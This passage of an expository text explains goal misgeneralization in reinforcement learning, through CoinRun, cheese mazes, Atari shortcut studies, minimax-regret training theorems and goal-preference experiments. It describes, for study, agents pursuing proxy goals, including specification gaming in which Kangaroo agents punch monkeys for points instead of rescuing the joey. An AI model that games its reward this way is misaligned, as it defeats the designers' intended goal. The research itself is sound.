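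It is hard to say exactly what goal such an agent has. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports the same difficulty with a later version of the task and instead counts the keys the mouse carries. The relevant mazes had at most three reachable chests, so a mouse with more than three keys had probably put too much weight on collecting them. Changes in this count mirrored changes in reward, which suggests that low-scoring mice were still competent but used that competence to gather keys.

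### A formal test for pursuing a goal

"The agent competently pursues the wrong goal" is a judgment about behavior, and Langosco and colleagues tried to make it precise. They used a 2018 proposal by Laurent Orseau and colleagues for telling agents, which pursue goals, from devices, which follow fixed rules. Let $\tau$ be the path that the system took. The test compares two probabilities:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

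The first probability is how likely a system pursuing a reward function $R$ would be to take this path, if $R$ were drawn at random with probability $\eta(R)$. The second is how likely the path would be under a fixed rule $d$, also drawn at random. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new situation and the first probability is higher than the second on average over its paths.

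They tried this on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Each possible goal was to reach a particular square, and the imagined agent mostly took the best step towards it but sometimes moved at random. A device detected only what kind of square lay directly ahead of it (empty, wall, start or goal) and had a fixed response to each. Such a device can't easily produce a path that turns at the right point in open space, because every empty square gives it the same input. The table gives the probabilities as negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a more probable path.

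| Path | Under goal pursuit | Under a fixed rule | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders when it starts from a new place | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test classifies the path to the old place as goal pursuit as confidently as it does the two successful paths. It classifies the wandering path as not goal-directed. That path imitates a system that has memorized one route and gets lost when it starts elsewhere. The definition was meant to capture this distinction between goal misgeneralization and capability failure.

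However, all four kinds of path came from rules the experimenters wrote, not from a trained network. So the table shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly, but not that the CoinRun agent meets it. Applying the definition to that agent would require a list of candidate goals, including ones like "keep going right", with a probability for each. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that such a list is generally hard to choose and that the sums quickly become impossible to compute in large environments.

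### Shields, apples and a bad guide

Shah and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires that the agent be able to pursue the intended goal in the new situation. They count an agent as able if a little extra training would get it to pursue that goal. If the agent isn't able, they classify its behavior as a capability failure.

In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent moves around a grid world with apples, shields and monsters. It gains 1 point for collecting an apple and loses 1 for colliding with a monster. A shield earns no points, but when a monster hits an agent carrying one, both the shield and the monster are destroyed. The best policy is therefore to collect shields while there are monsters, and apples once the monsters are gone. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, then tested it for 200 steps.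 After destroying the monsters, it kept gathering shields and collected fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. It still collected some apples, so its goal lay somewhere between the intended one and "always prefer shields".

In another example, the agent has to visit colored spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order that changes from episode to episode. It gains reward for each correct sphere, loses reward for each wrong one, and can observe the rewards it has received. In training it often had a partner that knew the right order, and it learned to follow the partner. (It was also trained to predict the partner's position, but following earned no reward in itself.) When Shah and colleagues gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it still followed, steering around obstacles and repeatedly losing reward. It did far worse than an agent moving at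 random.

In another test, the agent's view was flipped upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The same trained network thus showed goal misgeneralization when it followed a bad guide and a capability failure when its view was flipped. The capability failure was much less harmful here.

### Atari agents and their shortcuts

Researchers built the CoinRun levels and the grid worlds partly to bring out such failures. Atari games are a better test of whether these failures arise unplanned, because professional developers designed the games for human players and agents usually train on the plain game score.

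In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents whose decisions people can read as a series of comparisons between objects on the screen. One agent chose its moves by the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. It did this because Pong's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6 percent.

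The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. Both their readable agents and ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play. The networks' failure was a surprise because importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's choice, had picked out the ball and both paddles, as one would hope.

Two earlier papers showed signs of the problem. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes Pong agents that often beat an opponent that always tracked the ball, but did no better than random against a person or an opponent that tracked it only part of the time. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) reports an agent that perfected a "kill shot" to the top or bottom of the screen, where the built-in opponent couldn't return it. The kill shot is a different kind of shortcut because an agent that uses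 it really is winning, but it may not work against another opponent.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered 17 Atari games to test whether agents had learned shortcuts. Most of the changes made the game easier or affected only its appearance, so greater difficulty could not explain a drop in score. More than 120 people also practiced an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played both it and an altered version. People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 altered games in this part of the study. Most agents' scores fell, often to almost nothing. The table shows scores before and after some of the changes for agents from three common training methods.

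| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all the cars on the road stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |

The IMPALA agents, which had a more complex network, still did well in Pong and Freeway, but even they lost more than half their score on 10 of the 15 games. Some simplifications raised scores. For example, the DQN agent's score in StarGunner roughly quadrupled when the flying enemies stood still.

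Blüml and colleagues treat the drops as evidence that the agents had been choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons. That seems fair, but an agent can rely on the wrong cue without pursuing the wrong goal, and the diagnosis differs across the four games in the table.

The Breakout result is a capability failure. The agents no longer recognized the paddle and the ball, and there is no reason to think they were competently doing something else. The result in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, is also a capability failure. Crossing is easy when the cars are standing still, but the agents scored 0, which means the chicken never got across. The agents may have been pursuing some other aim, but nobody has identified one.

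Kangaroo is different because its reward doesn't match the intended goal. According to the game's description, the mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. But Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to punch monkeys on the bottom floor instead, because that earns more points. Their behavior in the ordinary game fits the reward they got, so this is specification gaming, like the boat that circled in the lagoon. If the monkeys are removed, an agent whose goal is to punch them has nothing to pursue. We can't tell from its score of 0 whether it wasn't pursuing the joey or hadn't learned how to reach it.

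Pong is the hardest case to classify because two descriptions fit the scores. The agent can be described as pursuing the goal "stay level with the other paddle", which would make its failure against a still opponent a case of goal misgeneralization. It can also be described as trying to return the ball and using the other paddle to work out where the ball was. The failure would then be one of capability, since the goal was correct but the method of locating the ball was unreliable. With the opponent invisible, capability failure is the better description, because the agent had no paddle to stay level with and played no better than chance.

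CoinRun doesn't have this ambiguity. An agent that was pursuing the coin and used the right-hand end only to locate it should turn back if it finds no coin there, at least if it can see the coin behind it. The agent in Armstrong's example instead kept jumping at the wall.

In *JAXtari*, the most recent work in this line, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) extended the Atari results to more games and more kinds of change. They rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch in code that is easy to edit, trained PPO agents on 15 of them, and tested the agents on altered versions, where their scores rarely improved. In the rewritten Kangaroo and Bank Heist, agents found the same shortcuts as in the originals, so these shortcuts don't depend on the quirks of one implementation. But the study measures changes in score, so, like its predecessor, it can't easily distinguish wrong goals from lost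 skills.

### Were the agents just missing information?

The agents in the basic CoinRun experiment trained only on levels where running right also led to the coin. One can therefore object that the experiment shows nothing about how hard it is to learn "get the coin", because the agents had no evidence that the reward was for getting the coin rather than for running right. A person who had seen only those levels would probably guess that the coin mattered, but mostly because they had played other games with coins.

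This objection is largely right for CoinRun and the cheese maze. Langosco and colleagues themselves write that goal misgeneralization is unavoidable in these environments unless the learner's inductive biases happen to favor the intended behavior.

Armstrong and colleagues showed that a single bit of information can identify the intended reward once the candidates are known. Their agent first trained on ordinary levels, then explored 50 levels with moved coins without receiving any reward there. An algorithm compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and the other for getting the coin. A person can pick the right candidate by looking at one typical image for each. After another 100,000 steps of training on the chosen candidate, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels, compared with 59.13 percent for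 the ordinary agent. It also turned back for coins it had passed.

This supports the objection, but besides the single bit, the agent needed images of levels in which the coin had moved, and those exist only if somebody has thought of moving it. The algorithm is proprietary, its makers tested it only on CoinRun, and the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins.

Missing information also doesn't explain why Langosco's agents consistently went right. If the training levels fit both goals equally well, one might expect some agents to go for the coin and others for the right-hand end. The length of the reward function can't explain it either, because "go right" and "get the coin" are about equally short as lines of code. Something about the network and the training method made going right easier to learn than getting the coin, which was the goal in the reward function.

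In some of the other cases, the training data was enough to identify the reward function. Shah and colleagues point out that their agent with the 25-step episodes did eat apples and get rewarded for them in training, and never got a reward for picking up a shield. Its reward record therefore showed that shields had no value of their own. But policy-gradient training only strengthens moves that led to reward, and while monsters were around, going for shields was a good move. The chests in Keys and Chests are similar, since the agent was rewarded only for opening them. For these agents, training put little pressure on the policy to follow the reward function in situations that hadn't come up.

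Pong gives a further reason not to attribute every failure to missing information. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects that their readable agents could use and retrained them. The agents then learned to play well whether or not the opponent was visible. The ball had always been on the screen, and the score was enough for the agents to learn to follow it once the easier cue was gone.

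None of this shows how often a correct reward produces a proxy goal. Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples provide little evidence of how likely such failures are in practice. The Pong agents and the sphere-visiting agent are better evidence, because the people who built those environments didn't set out to plant a misleading cue.

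## How many corrective cases training needs

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of CoinRun agents with the coin in a random place in some fraction of the training levels, then tested them all on levels with randomly placed coins. When just 2 percent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, or about 2,000 of the usual 100,000, agents went to the end of the level without the coin far less often than agents trained without any such levels. Higher fractions reduced these failures further.

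Goal misgeneralization was harder to fix in the cheese maze than this suggests. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the upper right corner, and gradually widened the region from size 1 to size 16. Even a small region puts the cheese off the exact corner in most mazes. As the region grew, the mice got better at finding cheese placed at random anywhere in the maze, but they kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

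A likely reason is that many of these mazes were corrective cases, but the mouse lost little in each by heading for the corner. If the cheese is always near the upper right corner, a mouse that goes there first and looks around wastes only a few steps. A randomly placed coin can be anywhere in the level, and an agent that misses it gets no reward. The effect of corrective cases therefore depends on both their number and how much the agent loses by following the proxy in each one.

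### What counts as a corrective case

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* makes this precise. Let $\theta$ be a level, $R$ the reward function for the intended goal, $\tilde R$ a reward function that would express the proxy goal, and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average in that level, with later rewards counting for less. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal:

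$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \;\subseteq\; \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible reward for the intended goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese.

Moving the cheese usually produces a distinguishing level, but not always. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy gets zero reward, so training on that level favors neither goal, wherever the cheese is.

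### How a proxy can survive a good average

The goal of ordinary training is to maximize the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in that mix. Real training never quite reaches the best possible average, so let $\varepsilon$ be how far below that average it may stop. Suppose the total reward in any level lies between 0 and 1.

The paper's first theorem is that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly is still within $\varepsilon$ of the best average. The proof uses a policy that is optimal for the proxy in every level. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels, by definition, and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. If it is later run on a mix with a share $\beta$ of distinguishing levels, it can fall more than $\beta C$ short of the best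 possible average.

For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 training levels are distinguishing, so $\alpha = 0.01$. For simplicity, the agent scores 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for missing it.

- A mouse that always finds the cheese averages $1000/1000 = 1$.
- A mouse that always goes to the corner averages $990/1000 = 0.99$.

Training can produce either mouse if it stops anywhere within 0.02 of the best average, but it excludes the corner-seeker if it always gets within 0.005. If the corner-seeker happens to reach the cheese in half of the ten levels, though, its average is 0.995, and training would have to get closer than 0.005 to exclude it.

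The theorem shows only that ordinary training can accept a proxy policy. Whether it does also depends on inductive bias, which the theorem leaves out. If training includes no distinguishing levels, greater precision doesn't help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves this as a lemma: if training may output any capable agent with the best possible training performance, it may output one that pursues the wrong goal.

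### Training on the worst mix of levels

The ten informative levels matter so little in the example because 990 others dilute them. An alternative is to let a second program, the adversary, choose the levels. It looks for levels where the agent has high regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward and what the agent earns:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

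The agent trains to make its regret small on whatever mix $\Lambda$ the adversary picks. The objective is called minimax expected regret:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\Lambda}\; G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

The adversary would respond to the corner-seeking mouse by dropping the 990 uninformative levels and presenting only the other ten. This would raise the mouse's average regret from 0.01 to 1, so training that gets within 0.02 of the best possible value would easily rule out corner-seeking.

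The second theorem generalizes this. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best value of the minimax objective is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward on *every* mix of levels. The proof assumes the policy can see which level it is in. Such a policy could in principle act perfectly in each one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mix the adversary could choose, including the mix it meets after training.

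If two levels look identical to the agent but require different actions, no policy can be perfect in both, so some regret is unavoidable and the guarantee can weaken.

In experiments where the adversary picked the levels on which the agent earned least, it mostly found mazes in which the mouse couldn't reach the cheese. For most training mixes, such mazes made up around 80 percent of its collection, compared with around 18 percent of ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents did badly even when the cheese was in the corner. An adversary that maximizes regret has no reason to choose an impossible maze, because the best possible reward there is zero and so the regret is also zero.

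Both theorems describe what an objective permits, but a real training run may not reach the optimum. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states the guarantee for a game between an agent and an adversary. If the two reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, the agent can solve every solvable level. The guarantee doesn't cover a run that stops before equilibrium.

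### Fifteen thousand moved cheeses

The researchers tested both kinds of training in three mazes, each on a 13 by 13 grid. The first was a version of the cheese maze, with the top left corner as the proxy. In the second, the cheese usually sat on a dish, and the dish was the proxy. The third was a version of Keys and Chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the distinguishing ones had 10 keys and 3 chests. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with runs at zero and 100 percent for comparison.

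With ordinary training, about 10 percent of training levels had to be distinguishing for agents to pursue the intended goal in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests. In the dish maze, about 1 percent was enough. Agents trained with smaller shares still did well in non-distinguishing levels. In distinguishing levels they competently reached the corner or the dish, so their failures were goal misgeneralization rather than a loss of skill.

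Ten percent of training episodes is a large number of corrective cases. Training in the corner maze lasted 200 million steps, and an episode could last at most 128, so each mouse played at least 1.5 million episodes. When 1 percent of episodes had the cheese somewhere other than the corner, the mouse saw more than 15,000 such mazes and still learned to go to the corner.

The update rule may explain part of this. In its simplest version, a run without reward changes nothing, so the mouse learns from runs with moved cheese only if it sometimes finds the cheese. A CoinRun agent reaches moved coins more than half the time just by running and jumping to the right. This could be one reason 2 percent was enough in CoinRun, but it is a guess, since the two experiments differ in many other ways.

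Longer training helped a little. In the dish maze with one distinguishing level in 1,000, the agent gradually stopped pursuing the proxy as ordinary training continued past 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem if longer training reduces $\varepsilon$. With rarer distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training didn't match what most adversarial methods achieved in 200 million.

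The number of corrective cases needed also depended on how conspicuous the proxy was. The mouse observed the dish maze as a stack of yes-or-no grids, one marking the walls, one the mouse and one the cheese. The researchers marked the dish in six identical grids to make it more conspicuous. When they used only one, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares of distinguishing levels. Extra copies made ordinary training much more likely to produce a dish-seeker, though they changed neither the reward function nor the mazes. The big arrow had the same sort of advantage over the small coin in the two-cue example. So the 1 percent threshold is not a property of the goal "reach the cheese", and a designer can't determine from the reward function how many corrective cases training needs.

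### Letting a program find the cases

The simpler of the two adversarial methods in the study keeps a collection of 4,096 levels where the agent seems to have high regret and trains the agent on them. The other, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of these levels. If one useful maze turns up, ACCEL can soon fill the collection with similar mazes.

In the corner maze, all the adversarial methods worked when 1 percent of the levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL, when it calculated regret exactly, was robust in all three environments at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. The extra training time was moderate. A run in the corner maze took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with about 40 for ordinary training.

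Adversarial training also sometimes worked when the corrective examples were weak. In one variation, the distinguishing mazes had the cheese only in a region near the corner, much like Langosco's widened region. Ordinary training failed for every size of region. The adversarial methods found these mazes and trained on them more often, and in some cases the mice learned to go to the cheese wherever it was in the maze.

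The researchers tried the cheese in 122 different places in a single maze, and some of the adversarially trained mice failed to get it when it was in certain spots.

When the original mix contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL's success depended on which edits it could make. Its standard edits added or removed walls and moved the mouse, but never moved the cheese. Starting from mazes with the cheese always in the corner, this version could not produce a distinguishing level, and it failed. When the researchers allowed an edit that put the cheese in a random place, ACCEL succeeded. The researchers didn't need to tell the adversary what the proxy was, but they did need to let it change the cheese's position.

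### When the regret estimate is wrong

Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible reward in a level. In the cheese mazes, a standard shortest-path algorithm finds it. In Keys and Chests, the exact method compares 21,600 possible orders for collecting the keys and chests in each level. Most tasks have no such method. The study's practical alternative was to use the highest reward the agent had ever earned in that level instead.

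This estimate can be far too low. Suppose the best possible reward in a level is 2.8, but the agent has never earned more than 1.5 and currently averages 1.4. Its true regret is 1.4, but the estimate is only 0.1. Because the level appears nearly mastered, the adversary chooses other levels, even though the agent still has much to learn from this one.

Something like this seems to have happened in Keys and Chests. Distinguishing levels had few chests, so the agent was unlikely to earn a high reward in those levels by luck, and the estimates of its regret were too low. ACCEL with these estimates did worse than ordinary training. It also did worse than the simpler adversarial method, apparently because it could alter levels more freely, so the errors in the estimates affected it more.

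According to *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), exact regret can't be calculated in complex environments because that requires the optimal policy, so practical methods approximate it. A newer approach prioritizes levels that the agent sometimes solves but hasn't mastered. This doesn't require knowing the best possible reward, but it could miss corrective cases. For example, a mouse that always waits in the corner never solves a maze with the cheese elsewhere, so that maze might get a low priority.

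### How much experience a more complex policy needs

The theorems about $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ describe which policies training can accept, but they don't predict which one it reaches first. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) uses the local learning coefficient to connect which policy comes first to the complexity of the policies.

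*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines this measure by how precisely a network's parameters have to be set. Around a trained network, there is some volume of parameter settings whose error is at most $h$ higher than the trained network's. As $h$ shrinks, this volume usually shrinks in proportion to $h^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. The coefficient is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters each time $h$ is halved.

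Lau and colleagues give two examples with two parameters each. If the error is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the good settings form a disk with an area proportional to $h$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the error is $w_1^2 w_2^4$, either parameter can vary a lot as long as the other is close to zero. The area shrinks only like $h^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. A low coefficient means that many settings have low error, and in this sense the solution is simple.

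Elliott and colleagues use regret as the error. They study an idealized learner that spreads probability over all possible parameter settings. After $n$ runs, it gives each setting a weight that falls exponentially with $n$ times its estimated regret. A region of settings can collect a lot of probability because its regret is low or because it contains many good settings. The balance depends on a quantity called the free energy,

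$$F \approx nG + \lambda \log n$$

where $G$ is the regret of the best policy in the region and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The learner favors the region with the lowest $F$. The regret term grows in proportion to $n$ and the complexity term only with its logarithm, so complexity matters most early on.

Now compare a simple policy with a more complex one that earns more. Let $\delta G$ be how much more regret the simple policy has, and $\delta\lambda$ how much larger the other policy's coefficient is. The learner switches from the simple policy to the complex one at the number of runs $n^*$ where the two free energies are equal:

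$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}$$

For example, if $\delta\lambda = 20$ and the simple policy has 0.01 more regret, the right-hand side is 2,000 and the switch comes after about 19,800 runs. With the same $\delta\lambda$ but only 0.001 more regret, the right-hand side is 20,000 and the switch comes after about 248,500 runs.

This also implies a number of corrective cases. If the simple policy pursues a proxy that earns the full reward in ordinary levels and nothing in distinguishing ones, $\delta G$ equals the share $\alpha$ of distinguishing levels. About 200 of the 19,800 runs are corrective when that share is 1 percent, and about 250 of the 248,500 when it is 0.1 percent. Making corrective cases ten times rarer therefore increases the total training by a factor of 12.5 but the number of corrective cases by only a quarter. If the proxy loses just a tenth of the reward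 in each corrective case, $\delta G$ is a tenth as large and the learner needs more than ten times as many of them. This is a reason to expect mazes with the cheese near the corner to teach so little. If no case separates the goals, $\delta G$ is zero and the switch never happens.

### From "up and left" to "go to the cheese"

Elliott and colleagues tested whether real training behaves like the idealized learner by training mice in a simplified corner maze, an 11 by 11 grid without inner walls. They used plain REINFORCE and the usual reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. In the main setting, the cheese was in a random place in 60 percent of training levels and in the top left corner in the rest. The grid has only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so they could calculate the regret exactly.

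The mice stayed with one policy for a long time and then changed quickly to another. The table gives the average coefficients for 25 networks, estimated by randomly nudging the parameters and measuring how much the regret rose.

| Stage | What the mouse does | Local learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goes up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Goes towards the top left corner, passing through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126 |
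| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

At each change, the regret fell sharply and the coefficient rose sharply, as the theory predicts. All three policies were trained with the same line of reward code. Elliott and colleagues point out that stopping training in their main example after 2,000 updates would have produced a mouse that preferred the corner. The reward function was correct, and more than half of the training levels were corrective.

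The stages a mouse went through depended on the settings. When the cheese was always in a random place, the mouse had no reason to favor the corner at any stage. In some settings where later rewards lost little of their value, mice skipped the second stage. Placing the cheese randomly in a higher share of levels didn't speed up every change. According to a formula fitted to the runs, mice moved from the first stage to the second after about 850 updates when 40 percent of levels had randomly placed cheese, and after about 990 when 60 percent did.

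The experiment supports the predicted order, from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. It doesn't test the formula for the switching point, and Elliott and colleagues say that exactly how their idealized learner relates to gradient descent is still an open problem, so the formula isn't a reliable way to forecast a real training run. With the measured gap of about 200 between the second and third stages and a $\delta G$ of 0.01, the formula predicts a switch after 248,500 runs, about 2,500 of them corrective. The ordinary mice in the walled maze had more than 15,000 corrective levels and still went to the corner. Their mazes and training rule were different, but the comparison suggests that real training can need far more corrective cases than the ideal learner does.

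### Where the cases come from

All of these results come from small simulated worlds, where the experimenters could create a corrective case by changing a position or a count. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* states two assumptions that matter outside such worlds.

One condition is that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing levels. A short, checkable goal helps here. The one-line reward for the cheese is right wherever the cheese is, so every new maze comes with a correct reward. But this advantage depends on the detector as well as on the length of the goal. In the experiment with the claw and the ball, more training scored through the same camera would have kept rewarding the agent for holding the claw in front of the ball. An adversary could make things worse by seeking out situations where a faulty detector gives the wrong reward.

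The other assumption is that the designer can train the agent in any distinguishing levels that are found. This requires a simulator, or a learned model of the world, that can produce such situations. If every situation available before deployment is non-distinguishing, more levels or a better adversary won't help. For that case, the researchers mention a different approach, in which the agent recognizes unfamiliar situations and asks an expert what to do.

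They also argue that the adversarial approach should improve as AI does, because a more capable learning system can also be a more capable adversary. This is plausible when there are few enough possible situations to search well. But in Go, where the rules give a correct reward for every finished game and programs can generate any number of games, adversarial training has still left weaknesses that new opponents can exploit.

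## Equally short goals that are not equally easy to learn

The reward functions for "reach the red cross" and "reach the black ring" differ only in the target object. If code length determined how easily a network learns a goal, these two should be equally easy to learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on twelve goals of this kind, then offered them other objects to see what they had learned to pursue.

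### Twelve objects and 298 agents

Each maze was an 8 by 8 grid in which every square had a 20 percent chance of being a wall. The agent saw the maze as an image. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for every other move, and each episode lasted at most 200 moves. The goal was a cross, a diamond, a plus or a ring, in black, red or blue. Some training mazes also held a distractor, a second object that gave no reward. Each of the 298 agents trained on one goal for 3 million steps of PPO, and many then trained on a second goal for another 3 million steps.

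The test mazes held two objects, and Brown and Young recorded which one the agent reached first, if it reached either. They added a new color (green) and two new shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond), which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran each agent 100 times on every pair. Most pairs don't include the object the agent trained on, so the reward function would give no reward for either choice, and neither would count as a mistake. The agent's choices on these pairs still show which features of the goal it responds to.

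The choices could easily have been a jumble. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent using the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. If objects $A$ and $B$ have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the agent should pick $A$ over $B$ with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 200 points, for example, means about 76 percent. They fitted the scores on three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict which object it would choose more often in the remaining quarter. The prediction was right for 89.73 percent of these held-out pairs, where guessing would get about half. (They left out near-ties, in which the two objects' rates differed by less than 10 percentage points.)

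A single ranking of the objects accounts for most of what an agent does, although nothing in its reward required its choices between unfamiliar objects to be consistent. The figure doesn't mean that agents went for their training goal nine times in ten, or that anyone could have known the ranking in advance. "Reaching nothing" was also ranked, and most objects scored below it, so an agent trained on a red cross hadn't simply learned to walk up to any object it saw.

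### What the agents carried over

Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a feature such as redness by averaging the agent's scores over all the red objects. Shape usually counted for more than color. Agents trained on crosses valued their target feature the most, and agents trained on black valued theirs the least, perhaps because the walls were black too. The reward code for the agent trained on a red cross differs by one word from the code for the agent trained on a red diamond, but the first agent strongly preferred crosses to red things, while the second strongly preferred red things and cared only a little for diamonds.

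Brown and Young gave every goal the same number of training steps and then looked at what the agent did. They didn't measure how long each goal takes to learn, so their results are evidence more about whether the agent pursues a goal than about how quickly it learns one.

Goals from the first stage of training often survived the second. An agent that trained on a blue object and then on a red cross came to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue and for the first object's shape. Across all two-stage agents without distractors, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in comparable agents never trained on them.

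An existing goal could also interfere with learning a new one. When an agent trained on one red object and then on a red cross, its preference for red grew, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. The training curves suggest that some agents had little left to learn because they were already collecting the reward. Scores often fell when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but in some runs they did not fall, because a feature shared with the old object already led the agent to the new one.

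### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals. Their method, latent policy gradients, simulates a very small version of the training in which ten numbers, written $w$, replace the network's 4.8 million parameters.

1. A list $\phi$ of ten zeros and ones describes each object, with one entry for each of the four colors and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and zeros elsewhere.
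2. The object's value is $v = \phi \cdot S w$. The table $S$, the saliency matrix, determines how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature raises or lowers the value of another.
3. With one object in the maze, the simulated agent reaches it with probability $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. With two, the probability of reaching object $a$ is $e^{v_a}/(1 + e^{v_a} + e^{v_b})$, where the 1 stands for reaching nothing.
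4. For each stage of training, the program changes $w$ in 100 small steps to raise the probability of reaching that stage's goal. A second stage starts from the $w$ that the first one left behind.

The quantity that the program increases also includes a bonus for randomness with weight $\tau$, which keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfect. Without a distractor, each step moves $w$ in proportion to

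$$(1 - \tau v)\,\sigma(v)\,(1 - \sigma(v))\; S^{\top}\phi$$

The first factor reaches zero when $v = 1/\tau$, so training stops once the goal object is valuable enough, no matter which of its features give it that value.

All 298 agents share the same $S$, $\tau$ and starting value for $w$, a total of 57 numbers that Brown and Young fitted to the observed choices. The fitted $\tau$ was 0.698, so the value of a goal object levels off at about 1.43.

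A simplified version can be worked out by hand. Suppose that features don't affect one another, that all values start at zero, and that each stage runs until it stops. Then the two features of the goal object share any increase in value in proportion to their strengths. The fitted strengths were about 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond, which gives these values:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
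|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.95 |

The stronger feature gets most of the credit, like the big arrow in the two-cue example. As in the real agents, this is the cross in the first row and red in the second. In the third row, red already supplies 0.81 of the 1.43 when the cross first appears. Only 0.63 remains, and the cross gets two thirds of it. The diamond keeps all its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. Offered a blue diamond and a blue cross, this simulated agent would slightly favor the diamond, even though its most recent rewards were all for crosses. If the stages were reversed, it would favor the cross.

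Psychologists found the same effect in animals and named it blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a bell learns little about a light that is later presented along with the bell. Brown and Young point out that their model closely resembles the Rescorla-Wagner model of 1972, which explains blocking by the same mechanism.

The full model predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in 87.71 percent of pairs, again excluding near-ties. When Brown and Young counted only runs in which the agent reached one of the objects, the figure was 79.03 percent, probably because this brings in many pairs where the agent seldom reached anything. Both figures come from the data they used to fit the model, but the model's error was hardly larger on held-out training sequences. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of two-stage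 agents far better than chance.

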